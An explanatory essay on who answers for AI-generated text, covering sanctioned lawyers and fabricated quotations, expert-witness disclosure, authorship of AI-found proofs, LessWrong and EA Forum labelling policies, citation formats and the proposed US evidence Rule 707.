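In 2026, *The New York Times* published a correction because an article by its Canada bureau chief contained a quotation fabricated by AI, according to Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026). The bureau chief's byline did not prevent the error. The newspaper has approved AI tools for its staff but bars freelancers from using them to draft, edit or rephrase their work, and it reportedly reminded freelancers of this rule in May.

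### What lawyers certify when they file

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which predates chatbots, requires a lawyer to sign every written motion. By presenting the motion to the court, the lawyer certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law and that its factual claims have or will probably have evidence behind them. A judge can punish a violation. State courts have similar rules, and these rules let judges deal with invented cases or quotations without any special law on AI.

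US courts have sanctioned dozens of lawyers for briefs in which AI made up cases or misquoted the law. Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in Santa Fe, was appealing a murder conviction for a client serving a life sentence, and gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials. He told the New Mexico Supreme Court in August 2026 that he had expected "a bulletproof summary". His brief went further than those in the other cases, with police testimony that nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The apparent inventions included statements that the gunman wore dark pants and a white shirt.

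On 9 September the court held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. It found that he had shown no remorse and no concern for his client. Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful, had made an honest mistake and had not understood how far AI could make up facts. Justice C. Shannon Bacon had already asked him whether he ever watched the news, saying that lawyers' reliance on facts invented by AI was "an above-the-fold story every single day".

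Aarons had the transcript, because he had given it to ChatGPT himself. The fault was also harder for others to notice than an invented case, which anyone with access to a legal database can look up. To tell that a witness never testified, they would need the trial record.

A lawyer who uses AI during a hearing may have no time to check its output. In November 2026 Tom Applewhite, a lawyer in an employment case in East St. Louis, Illinois, consulted AI on his phone to answer nearly all of Judge Nancy Rosenstengel's questions. *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom* (Davis, 2026) describes her order of 30 November, in which she wrote that he was "almost entirely dependent on it to address the court". Applewhite maintains that he used AI responsibly.

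Rosenstengel did not sanction him, but she changed her courtroom's guidelines so that lawyers may no longer use AI while presenting arguments at a hearing or trial. Her order is consistent with the more permissive rule for written filings, because a judge who allows AI only if someone checks its output has to forbid it when there is no time to check. A lawyer who drafts a brief with AI has days to read the cases it cites, while one who reads an answer off a phone in court has a few seconds.

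### Expert witnesses

An expert witness's opinion is itself evidence, unlike a lawyer's argument. In November 2026 Joanna Smith, a senior judge of the High Court in London, told a conference of expert witnesses to start disclosing their use of AI immediately (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). She warned that those who did not could face searching questions in cross-examination. Disclosure should cover tools that influence the content of their evidence, even indirectly.

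Smith co-chaired the working group behind a new report from the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales. The council recommends requiring experts to disclose when AI has produced or informed a significant part of their reports. It wants this rule added to the 2014 guidance on instructing experts in civil claims.

The proposed declaration differs from the one journals require. ICMJE wants the name of the tool. Smith expects experts to describe their method and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose, and to name the tool only in exceptional cases. This makes sense for a court, because the other side's lawyer can ask the expert about everything else. Readers of a journal article usually can't ask, so the article has to disclose more.

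In the family court case *Cornwall Council v M*, an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to generate a parenting assessment and assessments of relatives or friends who might care for the children. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give it considerable weight. The evidence stayed in the case but lost most of its use to whoever was relying on it.

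Smith described the main risk as "the erosion of independent judgment". A social worker can check an AI draft for wrong names and dates, but the court also relies on her impression, formed when she met the family, of whether the parent seemed able to cope. If the model wrote the conclusion and she merely found nothing wrong with it, it may not be her own opinion even though she signed it. Disclosing the use of AI helps because it prompts the other side to ask her how she reached the conclusion.

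### Who signs for a proof

Mathematicians disagree about who should be named as the author when a model finds a proof. Thousands of them have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI publishes such papers under the company's name, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). By late that month, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

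An author's name on a paper gives credit and assigns responsibility, and the three practices handle these differently. Naming Claude tells readers where the argument came from but gives them nobody to hold responsible, unless Anthropic answers for the paper as its publisher. A company can answer for a paper, and most of COPE's legal objections to AI authors do not apply to it, since it can own copyright and declare its interests. But a company's name does not identify anyone who understood the proof and is prepared to defend it.

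A human signature gives the text a named person who must answer for it, but that person may get credit for someone else's idea. Springer Nature's rules suggest a way around this, in which a human signs and takes responsibility, and a declaration states that the central argument came from a model. Readers can then judge whether the signer deserves credit as an author.

Responsibility may also matter less in mathematics than in medicine. A proof contains the reasons for believing it, so a qualified reader can check it line by line, and a computer can check some proofs. A reader of a clinical trial cannot examine the patients and has to trust the people who did. Requiring a human author for both therefore protects readers of the trial much more than readers of the proof.

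The byline can still affect who may cite the result. If *Science* applies its rule on cited sources to the names on a paper, a paper in the journal could not cite a proof that lists Claude as the author, but could cite the same proof under OpenAI's name, even if a model did just as much of the work.

### Whether signing leads to checking

Aarons signed his brief, the Canada bureau chief had a byline, and the surgery paper in which most of the references seem not to exist had named authors. A signature therefore does not guarantee that anyone has checked the work. These cases can't show how often signed work goes unchecked, though, because lawyers and reporters who check their work don't make the news.

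Two studies of submissions to JAMA Network and BMJ journals found that between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) says these figures probably understate actual use. By comparison, an estimated 89% of biomedical papers show signs of AI-assisted writing. The disclosure rates are not directly comparable with that estimate, because they are based on statements in submitted manuscripts rather than traces in published papers, and many journals exempt minor language corrections from disclosure. I doubt these differences explain the whole gap.

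Some authors don't disclose AI use because they fear that editors will hold it against them, according to RheumNow, and others don't know how to disclose it. *Science*'s policies describe no step for detecting AI text, as Manusights points out, so disclosure depends on the author. The much higher disclosure rate in mathematics suggests that disclosure can become normal where authors expect less suspicion, though the fields differ in other ways too.

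Even if every author disclosed using AI, the disclosures would not show that they had checked its output. An author can declare that she used a chatbot and never open the papers it suggested. A fair test of a journal's disclosure rule would compare similar papers from before and after its adoption, and count the references that fail to support their claims.

The time needed to check AI text depends on the kind of error. Aarons could probably have exposed the invented witnesses in minutes by searching the transcript for their names. To find what ChatGPT had left out, such as an objection that might have won the appeal, someone would have had to read the whole transcript, which is the work he had hoped to avoid. Looking up thirty cited titles might take an hour, but reading the papers closely enough to confirm what they support could take days. Wiki Education's check of flagged articles occupied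 about half its staff for a month.

A fine can be a weak incentive to check AI output. In a hypothetical case, a lawyer on a fixed fee needs 20 hours to read a transcript and could earn $300 an hour on other work, so he could earn $6,000 by skipping it. If relying on an unchecked AI summary led to a $5,000 fine half the time, the average fine would be $2,500 and he would still gain $3,500 on average. Deterring him would therefore also depend on the threat to his licence and reputation. A lawyer who bills by the hour has less reason to skip the reading, because the client pays for it.

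Institutions can also do some of the checking themselves. *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026) describes how *Science* has worked with the company DataSeer to evaluate whether authors share their data and code as the journal's policy requires. A journal could similarly look up every reference in a submission. This would catch most fabricated titles with little effort and leave editors and reviewers more time to look for real papers cited for claims they don't support.

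Signing still has value when checking fails. The *Times* could correct its article, and the New Mexico court knew whom to summon. But the person who signs does not bear all the consequences. Aarons paid the fine, while his client had to wait for a public defender to start on an appeal that already had a false brief in it. The public defender took over on 2 September. A court can punish Aarons only because he needs its permission to practise, and nobody has similar power over a resident who posts a chatbot's answer about the footbridge under a pseudonym.

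## Forums and the view that AI text should be marked and kept apart

A discussion forum can delete a post or close an account, but it can't fine anyone, and a banned user can often come back under another name. Some forums have settled for a more modest rule than journals and courts have, allowing AI text as long as readers can tell which words came from a model.

Supporters of this rule argue that AI text isn't testimony and that readers should be able to choose what they read. The first reason underlies the policy of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. The second is the main argument on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, whose users discuss how to do the most good.

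### The argument from testimony

The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* begins with an objection to its own thesis. If two people think differently but publish identical texts, readers see only the text, so it is hard to see why the thinking should matter. The essay answers that how we should take a text depends on what produced it. A resident who hears "the bridge closed in 1987" from the engineer who closed it has good reason to rely on the statement, but she doesn't if she hears the same words from someone who is guessing.

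The first premise is that people who read each other's words care mainly about the mind behind them. Most statements are hard to check, so readers have to defer to one another and keep track of who has been right about what. In the essay's example, David thinks his group should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has one witness instead of two, and he can find that out by questioning them. AI text tends to repeat a rough consensus without sources, so readers have nobody to question about where a claim came from.

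The second premise is that AI text as of 2025 has no such mind behind it. In a reply to a reader, the essay's author accepts that models may have the mental states needed for grammar, or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq. On this view, however, they lack the deeper processes that create new concepts, and they will not keep thinking about a question after the chat ends and come back with a correction.

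The essay concludes that AI text cannot do what human text does in communication, that nobody should share it as though a person had written it, and that readers are unwise to read it that way.

It also argues on practical grounds that if an AI text contains something surprising that the poster hasn't investigated, the poster doesn't know enough to publish it. A poster who has investigated could write something better unaided, and a text with nothing surprising in it hardly needs posting. The weak point is the claim about posters who have investigated, since someone may have spent a week in the archives and still write poor English.

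Readers disputed the premise about minds. One pointed out that GPT-5, given a hard scientific task, ran code and corrected itself, which most people would call investigating. The author replied that the essay referred to the kind of investigation that produces new and interesting concepts. That narrower claim is harder to defend now that mathematicians are arguing over who should sign proofs found by models. The social part of the premise has held up better, because a model whose answer someone pasted into a forum has no reputation there and doesn't receive the replies.

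The word "categorically" in the essay's conclusion is also too strong, as another reader showed with two imaginary posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify is a counterexample to a famous mathematical conjecture. The other collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses from interviews with Vietnam veterans. If both turned out to be AI output, the accounts would be worthless but the number would be as valuable as before. The argument therefore applies to text that readers have to take on trust. A comment that gives the year the bridge closed is like the number if it links to the newspaper report, and closer to the veterans' accounts if it doesn't.

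LessWrong's policy does not depend on what models are. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the moderators say the norm is compelling even for people who doubt the premise about minds, because it is enough that the poster did not produce the text.

This reasoning implies that the same rule should cover human ghostwriters. One reader of the essay agreed, and thought ghostwriting had never become a problem because hiring a ghostwriter costs far more than generating a few words with a model.

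### Philosophers on machine testimony

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, reach a similar conclusion without discussing forums. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defending it with reasons. They argue that a machine can't assert anything because nobody can hold it responsible for its actions, and that its output therefore gives no reason for belief unless a person vouches for it.

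Brandom gives the example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. But the parrot has not committed itself to anything that follows from its words, such as the claim that the thing isn't green.

Vouching doesn't require understanding how the machine works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has watched it give correct results over time. In practice this is close to treating the output as an instrument reading, except that a person must also answer for it. The resident could not meet that condition by saying that the chatbot told her so, which would be an excuse and not a justification. She would need some reason to think the chatbot is reliable about local closures.

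Freiman objects that theories of testimony were made for humans. They usually require a witness to intend to testify, be open to blame and be someone others can trust. Yet philosophers already count some writing as testimony even though its author did not mean anyone to read it, such as Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death. Freiman's category of "AI-testimony" puts the responsibility on the people and organisations behind the system but leaves open how to divide it among them. In the bridge example, a company might be held responsible for a date that none of its employees has ever thought about.

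Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, goes further and rejects both premises of the usual argument against machine witnesses. The first is that a witness must believe the claim, intend to testify, be responsible, be trusted and be able to make assertions. The second is that chatbots meet none of these conditions.

The dispute matters less to someone who only wants to know what year the bridge closed. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that AI output has no literal meaning because models lack the necessary intentions, but accept that people can gain knowledge from it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) likewise denies that AI systems make assertions but allows that they transmit knowledge in a different way. A chatbot's answer can therefore fail as testimony and still be a good reason to believe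 that the bridge closed in 1987, if the chatbot is usually right about such things. The argument from testimony supports labelling AI text, because a reader who thinks the words are the resident's own is mistaken about whom she can question.

### LessWrong's labelled blocks

Under LessWrong's earlier policy, anyone who wrote with AI was supposed to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or 20 minutes on a 1,000-word post. Writers could include only information they had verified and understood, and they had to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. The style condition amounted to a ban, and the moderators admit that they enforced it mostly consistently against new users and very inconsistently against established ones. LessWrong now marks the policy as replaced, except for its section on posts by AI agents.

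The March 2026 policy classifies text by how it was produced. "LLM output" covers text that a model wrote, even if a person revised it, and human text that a model substantially revised. The term does not cover code, human text with light AI edits, or human text containing facts, arguments or examples that the writer found with a model's help.

The forum requires writers to put LLM output in a block with the model's name at the top, or in a collapsible section that contains nothing else. It automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its detector, software that estimates from the wording whether AI wrote a text. Established users used to be exempt from automatic rejection. The forum is also unlikely to approve new users' posts that consist largely of labelled blocks.

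Neel Nanda, an AI researcher with several popular posts on the site, objected that the rule put very different ways of working into one category. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his writing, and edits the result. As he read the policy, he would have to label whole posts, and readers would take the label to mean low-quality AI text that they should ignore. He would rather have broken the rule or published elsewhere than label his posts this way. He proposed letting authors choose from a scale of AI involvement.

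A moderator answered that a scale would defeat the purpose. Posts on LessWrong often include remarks such as "I was surprised by X", and a reader who learns that a post is half AI-written can't tell which of those surprises a person felt. Nanda then suggested having authors state that they stand by the whole piece as if they had written every word. The moderator said that this was roughly the real standard, but that people, including many with high standing on the forum, were surprisingly bad at judging whether they met it.

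The moderators had not considered dictation when they wrote the policy, and they agreed that dictated text with light editing counts as human. Writers of more heavily edited posts may ask permission to leave out the block. The moderators also cleared the four posts that worried Nanda, which had scored zero on the detector and did not read like AI text to them. This was sensible, but the policy defines LLM output by how the text was made, and the moderators had only the finished text to go by.

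One case from the same discussion gives some support to their doubts about self-assessment. A commenter who had dictated two-thirds of a long series and had Claude clean up the transcripts at first reported no loss of quality. On rereading, they found the transcripts "basically useless" and replaced nearly every sentence. They mostly blamed the dictation, which had been too thin to explain difficult ideas to other people. So the commenter had misjudged the draft, but Claude had not necessarily added anything they didn't mean.

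Others worried about the condition that human text must not borrow a model's language, because a writer who has discussed a topic with a chatbot can hardly avoid picking up a term or two. The moderators replied that they meant whole phrases, such as the headings that chatbots often use, and that people should feel free to talk to models while they write.

Many readers also complained that they couldn't see the blocks. The text inside is set in a sans-serif font and the rest of the post in a serif one, and some readers took a block of several paragraphs for a single sentence or paragraph. A subscriber who used a feed reader saw no marking at all. One moderator defended the design, saying that it was meant for readers who wanted to find out where a passage came from and that a more obtrusive block would discourage people from using it. Another wanted the blocks to look like quotations, so that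 nobody skimming would mistake AI text for the author's. Both have a point. The readers who most need a label aren't looking for one, but an honest writer loses more of the audience when the label is impossible to miss.

### The EA Forum's automatic labels

*EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) presents the forum's rule as a middle way between banning AI text and relying on readers' votes. They argue that a ban would hurt writers who find that AI helps them get their ideas across, and that some readers don't mind AI text. Votes, however, come too late to help a post's first readers. Tremlett has seen many posts that look well made but turn out to contain a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas and padding. Forum user Vasco Grilo replied that people could skim such posts and downvote them.

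Nick Laing, another user, argued for labels even on good posts. He wants to know whether he is talking to a person, and he compared undisclosed AI text to an article half written by an uncredited research assistant. In the comments at EA Forum (2026), one user likened labels to the ingredient lists on packaged food. Someone replied that we need those lists because we can't see what is in food, whereas everything in a text is there to read. This is a good answer for an argument that a post sets out in full, but not for a claim like the year the bridge closed, since the words on the page don't show whether anyone has grounds for it.

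The first version of the policy, dated 7 May 2026, required authors to disclose AI writing themselves, at the top of the post. This failed in two ways. People who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, added unnecessary notes, and one user thought the warning box was scaring them into it. Low-effort AI posts opened with assurances that the author had substantially edited the text and endorsed it.

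The incentives made this likely. Tremlett acknowledged that he had wanted to make using AI for final drafts slightly more burdensome. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a user who sometimes writes with AI, warned that people might work in ways that made their posts worse in order to avoid the note. Although a dishonest author could use the note as an advertisement, honest authors bore its full burden. The forum has not published how many authors got the note wrong, so its experience is weaker evidence than a count, though it fits the low disclosure rates at medical journals.

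On 3 July, eight weeks after the first version, the forum stopped requiring disclosure. It now runs every post through a detector called Pangram and assigns one of four bands:

- no label
- "Partly AI-written"
- "Mostly AI-written"
- "~Entirely AI Written"

The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and they set the boundaries leniently, expecting some posts with a little AI text to go unlabelled. Authors can see the label a draft will get before they post it, and can dispute it with the moderators. Comments and "quick takes" (short posts) get no label, although the forum would appreciate a note from authors who use AI for them.

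The moderators call the detector "remarkably accurate", but they had already been using it to decide which posts needed disclosure, so their impression of how many authors under-disclosed comes partly from the detector itself. Independent tests of detectors are a better guide to how often the labels are wrong.

### Errors that a label does not catch

Both forums label wording, but a false claim can do harm no matter who worded it. Brad West, an EA Forum user, objected that someone who relies on mistaken AI research and writes it up unaided uses AI worse than someone who checks the research and lets a model draft the text. Only the second person's text gets a label. Laing replied that both humans and AIs can do good or bad research and that readers' votes will sort it out, but that readers can't tell whose words they are reading.

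His reply assumes that readers can judge the research. If the resident asks a chatbot about the bridge and then types "it closed in 1987" herself, LessWrong counts the sentence as human writing. Even if the EA Forum scanned comments, a detector would have almost no text to analyse. Her neighbours don't know the year, so they would vote on how plausible it sounds.

LessWrong's moderators picked out a post on solar storms for special recommendation, although some readers questioned the use of AI in its research. A commenter later reported showing the post to an expert, who judged its plasma physics "mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended the recommendation now thought that the post contained more errors than he would have wanted, but that its main thesis held up and most complaints about the AI research were beside the point. He may be right about the complaints, since people also make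 mistakes in physics without AI, but a label on AI wording would not have warned readers of the errors.

In its advice to authors, the EA Forum recommends using a model to find statistics on farm-animal laws if the author checks the sources, and discourages doing so without checking. But it calls this advice strong recommendations "rather than laws", and the labels don't reflect it. LessWrong's old policy prohibited unverified information outright, but the new one does not repeat the prohibition.

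One LessWrong user suggested flagging facts that came from a model and that nobody had independently verified. Another saw no real difference between relying on such facts and careless googling. The first user answered that many people overrate the models they use, so they are more confident in the resulting errors. The flag would be more useful than a label on AI-written wording, but authors would have to report that they hadn't checked their facts, and the EA Forum has just dropped a much easier form of self-reporting.

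### Stack Overflow's ban

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's technical questions, banned AI-written answers in December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release. The policy also forbids using a model to reword an answer. Moderators complained that ChatGPT's answers were often wrong but looked right, and that people could post them far faster than qualified volunteers could check them.

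Stack Overflow's reasons are closer to Wikipedia's than to LessWrong's. Someone whose program keeps crashing doesn't much care what the person answering believes or feels, as long as the fix works. Models have become far better at programming since 2022, so the objection that they make errors has weakened. But programmers who want a chatbot's answer can get one without Stack Overflow, and an answer from someone who has fixed the same problem may be worth waiting for.

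### What a citation of AI output should record

A label shows that a model wrote the text, but readers need to know more to examine its claims. LessWrong's moderators are considering letting authors add the prompt and the extent of human editing to each block of AI text.

The main academic style guides already ask for part of this. APA style, common in the social sciences, treats the company as the author. Its 2023 guidance asked for the model version and recommended quoting the prompt and putting long answers in an appendix. A 2025 update added a format for individual chats that have a link. MLA style, used mostly in the humanities, does not treat the tool as an author. An MLA entry describes the prompt, then gives the tool, version, company, date and web address. Chicago style puts the tool, company and date in a note, along with the prompt if the text doesn't mention it, and asks writers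 to say whether they edited the answer.

A correctly formatted entry doesn't make the chatbot a good source. MLA's guidance itself tells writers to check any sources a model names. The three formats also have no field for who checked the answer, which for a factual claim is the most useful thing to know. A fuller record for the footbridge might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the bridge | Reason to record it |
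|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The full name shown in the app | Another version may give another year |
| Date | 3 December 2026 | The model and the web pages it searches both change |
| Prompt | "When did the footbridge close?", word for word | "Why did the bridge close in 1987?" would have supplied the answer |
| Tools | Web search on; one local history website opened | The website can be checked, and may itself have copied a chatbot |
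| Transcript | A saved copy of the whole chat | Earlier messages affect the answer, and a shared link can stop working |
| Checker | The resident, against two newspaper reports | Someone can be asked what the reports say |

The transcript matters because the prompt alone is often not enough. The testimony essay tells people who post AI text to share the prompt instead, but one of its readers pointed out that after a long exchange, nobody could reproduce the answer without the rest of the conversation. Even a short prompt may produce a different answer the next time.

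If the resident has found the two newspaper reports, she can cite them and leave the record of the chat out of a forum comment, since it would only explain how she came to look for them. Few people in a town debate will read a six-line record, so if she hasn't checked, she can put the most important part in one sentence: "A chatbot gave me 1987, and I haven't checked it."

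## Evidence law and the view that AI output counts once shown reliable

A resident who writes "a chatbot gave me 1987, and I haven't checked it" is being honest, but her neighbours still don't know how far to trust the date. They could check the date itself or test whether the chatbot is reliable on such questions. Evidence law, the body of rules on what a court may consider, has developed the second approach furthest. On this view, AI output is an instrument reading, and a court should admit it if the party offering it shows that the system is reliable for the question at hand.

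### The argument from instrument readings

Courts have long accepted information from things that nobody can question under oath. Roth's *Machine Testimony* lists camera images, thermometer measurements and the opinions of expert systems as examples. If a nurse testifies that a thermometer showed 40 degrees, the jury believes the figure because thermometers work, even though a thermometer can't be held responsible for its reading. The argument is that a chatbot's answer likewise shouldn't be rejected for lack of a responsible speaker, provided that someone has tested the chatbot.

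People also don't need to know exactly how the system works. The legal scholars Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney make this point in an article excerpted in the briefing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence. They borrow a question from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Would you rather trust an experimental aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one that has completed 100 safe flights but has no explanation?

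How much the 100 flights prove is a matter of arithmetic. If each flight fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* safe flights in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a conventional upper limit on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The limit is about 3% for 100 flights and 95% for a single flight. An airline would want far more than 100 flights, but a court valuing a damaged car might accept a 3% error rate. The formula also assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones.

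Critics dispute that assumption. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito argue that a judge has to assess the method as well as the results, and that she can't do this with a neural network. They describe an image system that learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag that appeared only on the horse pictures. Another told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Either system could have scored well on more photographs from the same collection.

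This is a strong objection to careless testing. Better testing would answer much of it, since trying the system on a photograph of a horse without the tag would have exposed the fault. But testers have to think of removing the tag, and some understanding of how a system works helps them guess what might go wrong.

A chatbot presents the same problem on a larger scale because, unlike a thermometer, it accepts any question. The law firm Marsh told the committee that what matters is whether a device "measures or infers".

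### The gap in American law

In federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. If the expert relied on AI, the judge examines the AI as part of the method.

The difficulty arises when nobody calls an expert. A police officer or technician may have typed in a question and printed the answer without knowing how the program works. Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because the witness only reports what appeared on the screen and offers no expert opinion of her own.

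The person offering the printout would still have to authenticate it, but that mainly means showing that it is what she claims it is. Rule 901 does mention evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but the standard of proof is low. The judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the point established, and does not have to be personally persuaded.

*United States v. Gafford* (2025) shows how little evidence of reliability a court may require. A woman who suspected that someone was taking her mail tested an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, by posting it to her brother, and it arrived. She then posted one to her own home and tracked it to the defendant's address. The defendant objected that she could not explain how the device worked, but the federal appeals court held that her testimony was a sufficient foundation. The result may well have been right, since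 AirTags have a long record outside the courtroom, but one successful delivery is compatible with almost any error rate.

In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case, a trial court was stricter. The government offered spreadsheets of messages that European police had intercepted from the encrypted phone service Sky ECC, and the defence argued that AI had probably helped create them. The government had only a certificate that someone had copied the files from a storage medium. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without further proof of accuracy.

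Judges can sometimes exclude unreliable output under the existing rules. Daniel Capra, the law professor who prepares the committee's drafts as its reporter, thinks relying on this is risky because authentication was never meant to test reliability.

### Rule 707 as published and as redrafted

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. In June 2025 the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting panels, voted to publish it for comment, with only the Justice Department voting against, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The text appeared that August. The drafters rewrote it after receiving comments, and the May report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) contains the new version.

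| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to a human giving it | The product of "artificial intelligence", under the same two conditions |
| What the party must show | The requirements of Rule 702(a)–(d), by cross-reference | Four requirements in the rule itself: the evidence helps, has sufficient data behind it, comes from reliable methods, and applies them reliably to the case |
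| Expert | Not mentioned in the rule | Ordinarily needed to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence; other proof only in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice to the other side | Not mentioned in the rule | Required, early enough for a fair chance to respond |
| Exemptions | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof |

The redraft takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute. The definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives humans have set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence "real or virtual environments". The redraft also replaces the exemption for simple instruments, which many commenters found vague, with one for established facts. Courts already accept distances from Google Maps as established facts.

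Under an explanatory note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the people or things in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the output can be reproduced. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. But an expert may overcome this by describing the system's training and producing studies that show a low error rate. The note is therefore partly consistent with Jurs and DeVito's position and partly with the view that AI output counts once shown reliable.

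If the required expert persuades the judge before the trial, the party can then put the output before the jury without her. The committee considered requiring an expert at the trial too, but its members preferred the more flexible version.

### Two pictures and a similarity score

The committee's example of AI evidence is a program that compares two works of art. Suppose a painter sues a poster company for copying her picture of a harbour. Her lawyer's assistant runs photographs of both works through the program, which gives a similarity score of 91 out of 100.

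If an art historian had reached the same conclusion with the program's help, Rule 702 would apply. The assistant is not an expert, so the redrafted Rule 707 would apply instead. The painter's side must tell the company in advance that it intends to use the score, and will ordinarily need an expert to explain why the program is reliable.

The expert's first difficulty is that jurors can see for themselves that both pictures show a harbour with three red boats. The score helps them only if it gives them information they can't get by looking, such as how rarely two artists who have never seen each other's work produce pictures this much alike.

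To establish that, the expert needs to test pairs of pictures whose history is known. Suppose that 90% of copies score at least 91 against their originals, and that 20% of independent pictures of the same subject do too. A score that high is then 4.5 times as likely if the company copied the painting as if it didn't, which is useful but far from decisive. If only 1% of independent pairs scored that high, the ratio would be 90. Without this test, a score of 91 therefore means very little.

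The judge would also want to know what images the program was trained on and what images it was given to compare. If its developers trained it on photographs of oil paintings and the poster is a flat digital print, the error rates may not apply. Perhaps the assistant photographed both works in the same frame, under the same lamp, and the program matched the frames rather than the works. The company's lawyers could check for this by cropping the photographs and running the comparison again, which is one reason the notice requirement matters.

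### The bridge in court

If the dispute over the footbridge reached a federal court and a resident offered to testify that a chatbot gave 1987 as the year it closed, Rule 707 might not apply. The rule covers only output that would be expert testimony if a human gave it. A historian who worked out the date from incomplete records would be an expert, while a neighbour who remembered the barriers going up would be an ordinary witness. The chatbot did not clearly do either. If the judge decided that a closing date isn't an expert matter, the answer would fall outside the rule meant to cover it, and she would have to rely on other rules to exclude it.

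If she treats it as expert-like, an answer from the model's training alone is hard to defend as based on sufficient data, because nobody can show that the training text contained a report of the closure. If the chatbot searched the web and found a page, someone can produce the page, and the dispute is then about whether the page is right.

Then somebody has to show that the method works. An expert could take 200 bridge closures with known dates, put the resident's exact question to the same version of the chatbot, and count the right answers. Suppose 130 are right, or 65%. The resident's lawyer might argue that this makes 1987 more likely than not. But the judge has to decide whether the method is reliable, and few judges would accept an expert who was wrong 35% of the time. The chatbot could also be much more accurate on famous bridges than on obscure ones. If it got 90 of 100 famous closures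 right and 40 of 100 obscure ones, the relevant figure for the footbridge would be 40%.

In its comments on the rule, the New York City Bar Association also pointed out that a language model may answer the same question differently each time, and that judges would have to decide how much variation a reliable method can have. The expert could ask each question ten times and report how often the answers agree.

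Testing the chatbot would be absurd for one footbridge, because the expert would have to look up 200 dates in reliable records when looking up one would settle the matter. The newspaper reports from 1987 and 1989 would also be much easier to admit in court, because the federal rules treat newspapers as authentic without a witness and make an exception to the hearsay rule for documents written before 1998. Validation is worth the effort when people will use a system many times, or when no record exists to look up, as with a face in a blurred video. Most public arguments about dates, quotations and statistics are closer to the footbridge case, in which someone can look up the one fact in dispute.

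### What the critics said

The committee received 59 written comments on the published rule. Only three supported it without reservation, while 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it.

Many of them complained about the words "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), which campaigns for free markets, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated evidence. Another lawyer thought the phrase could cover pocket watches. Capra replied repeatedly that the rule covered only output equivalent to expert testimony, so it did not apply to a printed email. He was right about the text, but the wording needs attention because so many lawyers misread it.

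Switching to "artificial intelligence" does not fully solve this. The Justice Department noted that the definition differs from the one it uses, and that many forensic tools combine AI with other software. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, the Berkeley law professor who first proposed the rule, had suggested "computer-generated conclusions". Her phrase looks better suited to the purpose, because a jury faces the same difficulty with an unexplained conclusion whether a neural network or an ordinary statistical program produced it.

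The Justice Department objected mainly that the rule was premature. It saw only "a handful of anecdotal cases" and no demonstrated need. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association also preferred to wait and see what problems arose. Federal public defenders disagreed because they already see such evidence. Nicole Owens, a defender from Idaho, distinguished a tool that copies a phone's contents from one that analyses the messages to infer who is connected to whom. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) described police officers who testify that they used a tool as trained, without knowing how it works.

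According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the department also considered the rule redundant because it believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. *Gafford* suggests otherwise, at least for devices that an ordinary witness operates. And if parties do always call an expert, Rule 707 would seldom apply and would burden them little. The department's practical worries are more persuasive. It feared disputes over familiar technology, and cases that needed one expert to vouch for the AI and another to draw conclusions from it. A ruling on a widely used tool could also affect many later cases, which would give parties a strategic reason to fight over it.

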